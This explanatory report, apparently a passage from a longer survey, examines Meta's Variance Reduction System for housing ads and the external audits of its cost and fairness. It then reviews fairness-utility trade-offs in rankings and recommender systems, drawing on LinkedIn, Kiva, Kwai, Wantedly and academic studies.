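The consulting firm Guidehouse then checked Meta's compliance every four months. The first results below come from its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) and the later ones from its 2024 report of the same title. Both sets cover housing ads with at least 300 impressions.

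| Ads within the limit | Target, January–April 2023 | Result | Target, May–August 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance at most 10% | 80.6% | 87.6% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| Sex, variance at most 5% | 68.5% | 78.1% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| Race, variance at most 10% | 69.7% | 75.6% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| Race, variance at most 5% | 48.5% | 52.1% | 56.8% | 64.0% |

Meta also met the separate targets for ads with more than 1,000 impressions. In the 2024 report, Guidehouse calculated how much small samples and missing information about users could have inflated the results. Even in the worst case, 83.0 percent of ads were within the 10 percent limit for race, which was above the target.

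The privacy noise probably made Meta's results look worse on average. When Guidehouse tested the calculation on artificial data, the noise raised average variance from 5.0 to 6.7 percent. It also made the figures for individual ads unreliable. One ad's measured variance ranged from 2.9 to 26.3 percent across 30 runs on the same data.

These reviews are good evidence that Meta calculated its results correctly, but Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta supplied. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) points out that Meta proposed and paid Guidehouse, which ran no ads of its own and received no information about costs.

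### Thirty-six paired campaigns

Imana and colleagues ran the same ads with and without the VRS, using only tools available to any advertiser. They turned the system on by declaring an ad to be about housing. Meta requires advertisers to declare real housing ads, so they used six ads for other things: a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services.

They built each audience from North Carolina voter records, with 7,500 each of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. For the racial comparisons, they inferred race from users' media markets, as Ali and colleagues had done. Each campaign ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget. Six ads, two traits and three audiences for each combination made 36 pairs.

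The VRS did what the settlement required. It reduced racial variance from above 10 percent in all 18 comparisons to below 10 percent in all 18, and to below 5 percent in 15 of them. Variance by sex needed less correction because it was already below 5 percent in 15 of 18 comparisons without the VRS.

But across all the pairs, the VRS lowered average reach by 9.82 percent and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by an average of 12.02 percent. These are largely the same result. If $20 reaches 902 people instead of 1,000, the cost per thousand rises from $20 to about $22.17, or 11 percent.

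The advertiser's budget is the same either way, so a campaign that spends all of it brings Meta the same $20. The advertiser reaches fewer people for its money, and some users who would have seen the ad do not. Meta may have lost revenue from other ads that these displaced, but the experiment could not measure that.

Imana and colleagues expected the hair product ad to reach mostly Black women without the VRS, and the system did reduce its reach among Black users and among women. In four of the six comparisons for this ad, reach also fell in the other group. In a fifth, reach fell substantially in one group without a corresponding gain in the other. Baumann and colleagues had found this kind of leveling down in their simulations.

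The experiment's design limits what it shows about housing ads. Campaigns with larger budgets or ads that run for longer than a day might behave differently. Timmaraju and colleagues found that the improvement in Meta's own test took about two weeks to level off. The two versions of each ad ran on separate audiences to keep them from competing with each other, so they may have faced different competition from other advertisers. Repeating each comparison on three random audiences reduces this problem but does not remove it. The researchers also inferred race from location, which adds uncertainty because prices may differ between media markets and they did not repeat the test with the markets swapped.

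Imana and colleagues also had to estimate the eligible shares, which only Meta can see. They used the average makeup of the audience for ads that ran with the VRS, which was 42 percent Black and 58 percent white, and 45 percent male and 55 percent female. This method is partly circular because it makes those ads look close to the target. However, the accounts that Meta matched to the voter lists had almost the same makeup, 43 percent Black and 45 percent male, so the estimate is plausible. The findings on reach and cost do not depend on this estimate.

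### What the coverage targets miss

Variance is based on impressions rather than the number of people who see an ad. Imana and colleagues give the example of a platform that shows an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. Half of the impressions go to women, so the variance is zero if the eligible audience is evenly split between men and women, even though 100 times as many men as women see the ad. The researchers recommend measuring variance by reach instead.

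The coverage targets also give every ad the same weight. Up to 19 percent of housing ads with more than 1,000 impressions may exceed the 10 percent limit for race, and Meta can choose which ones. To estimate how much this could matter, Imana and colleagues examined almost 33,000 American political ads from 2024, which received 1.3 billion impressions. The largest 19 percent of the ads accounted for 78.9 percent of the impressions, compared with 19 percent for a random selection of the same size. If housing ads follow a similar pattern, Meta could meet the target while leaving most impressions unbalanced. The calculation does not show that Meta has done this, and separate targets for small and large campaigns would prevent it.

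The targets also permit leveling down, because they constrain each group's share of the impressions but not the total. Baumann and colleagues simulated a rule that prevented an ad's total impressions from falling, but the settlement has no such rule.

*Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), a guide for lawyers and regulators from the advocacy group Upturn, adds that the system does not address discrimination against people with a combination of traits. For example, if an audience has equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and an ad reaches 50 Black men and 50 white women, its delivery is balanced by sex and by race even though no Black women saw it.

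Ebadolahi also recommends a goal that does not depend on past ad delivery, which heavily influences the eligible shares. In the apartment example, men's target share was 60 percent only because they had seen more ads in the previous month.

### Employment and credit ads

The settlement covers only housing ads, but Meta (2023) presented the VRS as a way to balance audiences for employment and credit ads too. It later extended the system to those ads voluntarily. Imana and colleagues tested this extension by running the hair product ad under each label, on three audiences.

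| Label | Black share of impressions |
|---|---|
| None (no VRS) | 60–65% |
| Credit or employment | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

Assuming an estimated eligible share of 42 percent, variance stayed above 10 percent under the credit and employment labels. The voluntary version therefore did little for this ad. This is only one ad, but the result was consistent across the three audiences. Meta has no legally binding targets for these categories, and Imana and colleagues recommend that it publish the targets it uses. In January 2025, Meta replaced the credit category with a broader one for financial products and services.

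### A cheaper way to balance an audience

Imana and colleagues tested whether the higher cost was unavoidable by comparing the VRS with a much simpler method. They split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and compared the combined results with those of a single $20 campaign that used the VRS. As before, they ran 36 pairs.

Splitting the budget between groups reached more Black users, white users, women and men in the vast majority of comparisons, and at a lower cost per person. Unlike the VRS, it is also easy to explain, because advertisers can see how much they spend on each group.

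The experiment shows that at least part of the higher cost comes from Meta's design. Because the researchers compared budget splitting with the VRS and not with an ordinary campaign, they did not establish that balance adds no cost. An equal budget also does not guarantee an equal audience. If 1,000 impressions cost $10 for men and $12.50 for women, spending $10 on each buys 1,000 impressions for men and only 800 for women. Imana and colleagues acknowledge this and do not present budget splitting as a final solution. A stricter test would compare the reach of the two methods at the same level of variance.

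The cause of the difference is uncertain. The VRS may waste money by raising bids in more competitive auctions, which the ad would otherwise have lost, and lowering them in auctions the ad could have won cheaply. A campaign limited to one group can target the cheapest impressions within that group.

Advertisers would have trouble splitting their budgets by race or sex, because most do not know the race of the people in their audience and Meta does not let them target housing ads by sex. Meta could split the budgets for them, since it already estimates race for the VRS and offers tools that divide a budget automatically. It could also bear part of the cost by changing how it prices these ads.

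### After June 2026

Court oversight was due to end on June 27, 2026. It is unclear whether the court or the parties extended it, or whether Meta still runs the VRS. The Justice Department last updated its case page in January 2025, and the latest of the five reviews listed there covers ads that ended by August 2024.

Meta still had special categories for housing, employment and financial ads in September 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' web pages. This is weak evidence about the VRS, because Meta's process for identifying housing ads comes from a 2019 settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance. If the 2022 agreement expired on schedule, Meta no longer has to meet the coverage targets or send data to a reviewer, though the Fair Housing Act still applies to it. Researchers could check whether the system is still working by repeating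 the paired campaigns, which cost $40 a pair and need no cooperation from Meta.

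## What users lose or gain when rankings are made fairer

Meta's system adjusts the auctions that decide who sees a particular ad. Search engines and recommender systems instead rank many items for one user, and the items may be people, such as job candidates. A ranking can include every candidate who matches a recruiter's search, but the recruiter is far more likely to look at the first candidate than at the fiftieth. A fairness requirement changes the order, which can make the list less useful to the recruiter.

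### Exposure and the value of a ranking

An item's *exposure* is the attention it gets because of its position. Researchers often assume that attention at position j is proportional to

v(j) = 1 / log₂(1 + j)

The usual measure of a ranking's value to the user is *discounted cumulative gain* (DCG). It multiplies each item's relevance, here the probability that the user finds the item suitable, by the attention at its position, and adds up the results. Suppose an employer's search finds two men and two women:

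| Position | Attention | Applicant | Relevance | Value to the employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | Man | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.63 | Man | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.50 | Woman | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.43 | Woman | 0.74 | 0.32 |

The DCG of this list is 1.99. No other order of the four applicants has a higher value, because sorting by relevance maximizes DCG. Many studies divide DCG by this maximum, so that a perfect ranking has a value of 1, and call the result nDCG.

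The women are on average 5 percent less relevant than the men but get 43 percent less exposure. A lender could approve four applicants this similar, but a ranking can put only one of them first.

### Equal exposure through random mixing

No single order of these applicants gives men and women equal exposure, because the group with the first position always gets more than half of the total. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, solve this by choosing among several rankings at random. In the example, half of all employers could see the order man, woman, woman, man, and the other half could see woman, man, man, woman. Averaged over many searches, both groups get the same exposure. The employer's expected DCG falls by 0.6 percent, from 1.991 to 1.979.

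To find the best mix for a longer list, let P(i, j) be the probability that item i appears at position j, and let u(i) be its relevance. Then

exposure of item i = Σⱼ P(i, j) v(j)

expected DCG = Σᵢ Σⱼ u(i) P(i, j) v(j)

The user's utility and the fairness constraint are both linear in the probabilities P, so standard methods can quickly find the P that is best for the user while meeting the constraint. A theorem guarantees that some lottery over ordinary rankings produces these probabilities.

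Singh and Joachims give an example in which three men are ranked above three women, and each person is slightly less relevant than the one above. The men's average relevance is only 0.03 higher. The paper reports that the women get 30 percent less exposure than the men, but its own formula gives 45 percent. Giving both groups equal exposure lowers the employer's DCG by only 0.4 percent.

The loss is small because the applicants are almost equally relevant. If the women's relevances were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, equal exposure would require the same mix of rankings, but the employer would lose about 21 percent of the utility. Demographic parity can therefore reduce utility as much in rankings as in lending.

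Singh and Joachims also consider making each group's exposure proportional to its average relevance. In their original example, the men would then get about 4 percent more exposure than the women, and the employer would lose less than under equal exposure. But this rule may be impossible to satisfy. With the very low relevances, the men would need about 40 times as much exposure as the women, and even putting all the men first gives them only 1.8 times as much.

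Both rules hold only on average. An employer who searches once sees one ranking, and Singh and Joachims recommend showing a user the same ranking each time that user repeats a search. If only a few employers search for a skill, the applicants' actual exposure could be far from equal.

### The LinkedIn test

LinkedIn tested a fairness rule on a large number of real users, as Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019) describe in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*. Recruiters pay to search the site for candidates and message them. LinkedIn's model ranks the candidates by the likelihood of a successful hire.

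The rule compares the top of each list with everyone who meets the recruiter's search criteria. If 40 percent of those people are women, at least two of the first five candidates and four of the first ten should be women, and so on down the list. The algorithm fills one position at a time. If a gender is about to fall below its minimum, the algorithm picks that gender's highest-scoring remaining candidate. Otherwise it picks the highest-scoring remaining candidate whose gender has not reached its maximum. Geyik and colleagues compare the rule to equal opportunity, on the assumption that everyone who meets the search criteria is qualified.

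The test ran for three weeks in 2018 and involved hundreds of thousands of recruiters. A random half of them saw the adjusted rankings.

| Measure | Ordinary ranking | Fair ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Searches with representative results | 33% | 95% |
| Typical shortfall of the less represented gender in the top 100 | about 23% | about 1% |
| Messages sent | – | within 1% of the ordinary ranking |
| Messages accepted | – | within 1% of the ordinary ranking |

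Neither change in messages was statistically significant, and LinkedIn adopted the fair ranking for all recruiters.

### What the unchanged message counts show

The test is good evidence that LinkedIn could make its rankings much more representative without a large loss of activity, but weaker evidence about recruiters' welfare. A candidate accepts a message by replying positively, which does not show whether the recruiter made a hire, how long hiring took or how well the new employee performed.

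The effect on candidates is even less clear. Suppose recruiters send 1,000 messages, 400 of them to women. If the fair ranking leads them to send 450 to women and 550 to men, the total stays the same, but 50 messages go to women instead of men. The total also stays the same if recruiters skip the women who moved up the list and contact the same people as before, but then the more representative list has helped nobody. Geyik and colleagues do not break down the messages by gender, so their results are compatible with either possibility.

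The design also makes long-term effects on candidates hard to measure. Recruiters in both halves of the test searched the same pool, so a woman could appear in both kinds of ranking. If she found a job, the comparison could not show which ranking had helped her.

### Why varied tastes make fairness cheaper

Recommender systems often serve users with different tastes, which can make it easier to treat items fairly. In *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations*, Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg (2024) study a platform that recommends one item to each user. They measure a user's utility as a share of what they would get from their favorite item, and an item's utility as a share of the value it would produce if every user saw it. Full item fairness means maximizing the utility of the worst-off item.

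Suppose all users value item A at 0.9 and item B at 0.1. Full item fairness requires showing each item half the time, so users get an average of 0.5, or 56 percent of what they would get from A. If half of the users have the opposite tastes, the platform can show everyone their favorite, so both items do equally well and no user loses. Greenwood and colleagues prove that when there are two types of user with opposite tastes, and any number of items, users lose less as the two groups become closer in size.

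They therefore advise platforms to apply item fairness to all users together, not separately to groups with similar tastes.

### Users whose tastes the platform doesn't know

Item fairness can be especially bad for new users. Suppose there are three items. Half of the users value A at 0.9, B at 0.1 and C at 0.05, and the other half value C at 0.9, B at 0.1 and A at 0.05. B is nobody's favorite, but full item fairness requires showing it to about 49 of every 100 users.

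Now suppose 20 of the 100 users are new, and the platform estimates their tastes by averaging everyone else's, which gives values of 0.475 each for A and C and 0.1 for B. Showing B to a new user then appears to reduce utility by only 0.375, compared with 0.8 for a user whose tastes are known. The algorithm therefore shows B to all 20 new users before showing it to anyone else. The table gives a new user's expected utility as a share of the best possible, assuming that without item fairness the platform would choose between A and C at random.

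| | If the platform knew the user's tastes | If it uses the average |
|---|---|---|
| No item fairness | 100% | 53% |
| Full item fairness | 57% | 11% |

Poor estimates reduce the new user's utility by 47 percent without item fairness and by about 80 percent with it. Greenwood and colleagues prove that in this kind of population, the loss is never more than half without item fairness but can be almost total with it. An almost total loss is possible even if the algorithm is designed to protect the worst-off user, because it relies on the same poor estimates.

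They tested both ideas on arXiv, an online archive of research papers, by recommending its 2020 computer science papers to researchers. They estimated each researcher's interest in a new paper from how similar it was to the researcher's earlier work. Users lost fairly little when the worst-off paper was guaranteed up to 90 percent of its best possible result, but they lost much more in the last steps toward full fairness. Groups of researchers with similar interests lost more, as the theory predicts.

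The experiment did not confirm the warning about new users. When the researchers hid the past work of 10 percent of users, those users got poor recommendations with or without item fairness, and the fairness constraint did not increase the average loss from poor estimates. The theorem describes a worst case, so a platform would need to check whether its own new users are at risk.

### Longer lists

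Most platforms recommend more than one item at a time. *Equity by Design?* (Seputis, Timans and Verma, 2026) tested how the number of recommendations affects the fairness-utility trade-off, using film ratings, Amazon reviews and simulated data. The fairness requirement was that each item appear in a minimum number of users' lists. Even the strictest version barely reduced users' average utility when each user received one recommendation, but it reduced utility by 15 to 25 percent when each received ten.

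A platform with one slot per user can often find enough people who like a neglected item almost as much as their favorite. With ten slots, it uses up each person's favorites and must fill the remaining slots with items they like less. Users lose the most when many of them want the same few items.

However, the one-item result for films may mean little because the full dataset has 943 users and 1,680 films. With one recommendation per user, some films must be left out, so the highest possible guarantee is zero. The study also assumes that users pay equal attention to all ten positions. In reality, a platform might lose less by putting the required items near the bottom, where users probably pay less attention, though those items would also gain less.

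Moderate fairness requirements increased sales in some of the simulations because they steered buyers away from items that would sell out. The researchers also found gains in total sales value, but they had assigned higher values to less popular items, so this result is weak evidence about real revenue.

Guaranteeing suppliers a minimum audience can also help users later by keeping those suppliers on the platform. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) gives an example with 210 users, only ten of whom prefer a certain creator. The creator is likely to leave unless at least a tenth of users, or 21 people, see their work. To meet this minimum, the platform must show the work to 11 people who would prefer something else. If it doesn't, the ten fans will probably lose their favorite creator.

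### Live tests on other platforms

Kiva, a nonprofit website where people lend small amounts to borrowers around the world, wanted to help loans that were slow to attract money. *A Performance-preserving Fairness Intervention for Adaptive Microfinance Recommendation* (Burke, Ragothaman and colleagues) reports a 20-day test in 2021 in which Kiva replaced the second row of loans on its page with loans that were unlikely to reach their funding target that day. Logged-in users added loans from the new row to their baskets 38 percent more often than from the row it replaced, and anonymous users did so 126 percent more often. Activity in the other rows did not change significantly.

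The lenders therefore seem to have lost nothing, but many of them use Kiva to help people and may have welcomed the chance to support a neglected borrower. Recruiters or shoppers might react differently. Also, a lender who adds a loan to a basket has not yet funded it.

The short-video platform Kwai tested whether more exposure for new videos would encourage their creators. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Creator-Side Recommender System*, reserved 2 percent of exposures for a system that finds suitable viewers for each new video. They split creators and viewers into separate groups, so that viewers in one group saw only that group's creators. The first version of the system increased the number of new videos that reached 1,000 views by 11.7 percent. In a 21-day test of the final version, the number of creators who posted on a given day gradually rose to 2.9 percent above the comparison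 group. The researchers say that viewers' activity and watch time did not fall, but they give no figures.

A test on the Japanese job site Wantedly came closer to measuring what candidates gain. Ute, Ichimura and Saito (2026), in *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable*, gave higher rankings to candidates who had recently received fewer than three messages from recruiters, if they were a reasonable match for the job. The test ran for four weeks in late 2025, with about 3,000 recruiters in each group. With the new rankings, candidates' odds of leaving the site were about 4 percent lower and there were 5.4 percent more matches, but neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers found no sign that more companies left.

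These three tests suggest that platforms can often move some attention to neglected people or items without a noticeable loss of activity. None of them imposed parity between groups such as men and women, so they don't show that strict parity would have as little effect on activity.

### What clicks leave out

Most of these studies measure users' utility by what users do on the platform. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a review of research on recommender systems that learn from users' reactions to their recommendations, found that click-through rates and nDCG were the most common measures of performance. Clicks are a proxy label, like health costs in the hospital algorithm. People click partly because an item is near the top, so past clicks can make the existing order look better than it is. A platform can reduce this problem by occasionally changing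 the order at random and comparing how often people choose the same item in different positions.

Even a real increase in activity may not benefit users. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment on a video platform in which a campaign changed at most one in 400 recommendations but increased total use by about 2 percent and use at night by nearly 15 percent. The platform gains from the extra use, but a viewer who stays up late may not. Rankings can also affect users without changing how active they are. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* reports a six-month experiment in which new ranking algorithms reduced political polarization without lowering engagement.

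Exposure is also an imperfect measure of what the ranked people gain. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (2025) points out that a streaming service can recommend a musician to listeners who aren't interested, or only to existing fans. It suggests counting the new listeners who play a recommended song to the end. *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (2026) argues that matching platforms should measure whether people stay, because people need different amounts of exposure and equal treatment may not keep them. But retention can be misleading on a job site, where a candidate may leave because they found work.

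Asking people directly would avoid some of these problems. The Danish recruitment company Jobindex lets candidates rate the jobs its recruiters suggest, according to *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026). A site like LinkedIn could combine such ratings with records of interviews, job offers and how long new employees stay, and report the results separately for men and women. It could then tell whether a more representative list leads to more jobs for the people who move up, and whether it leads recruiters to make worse hires.
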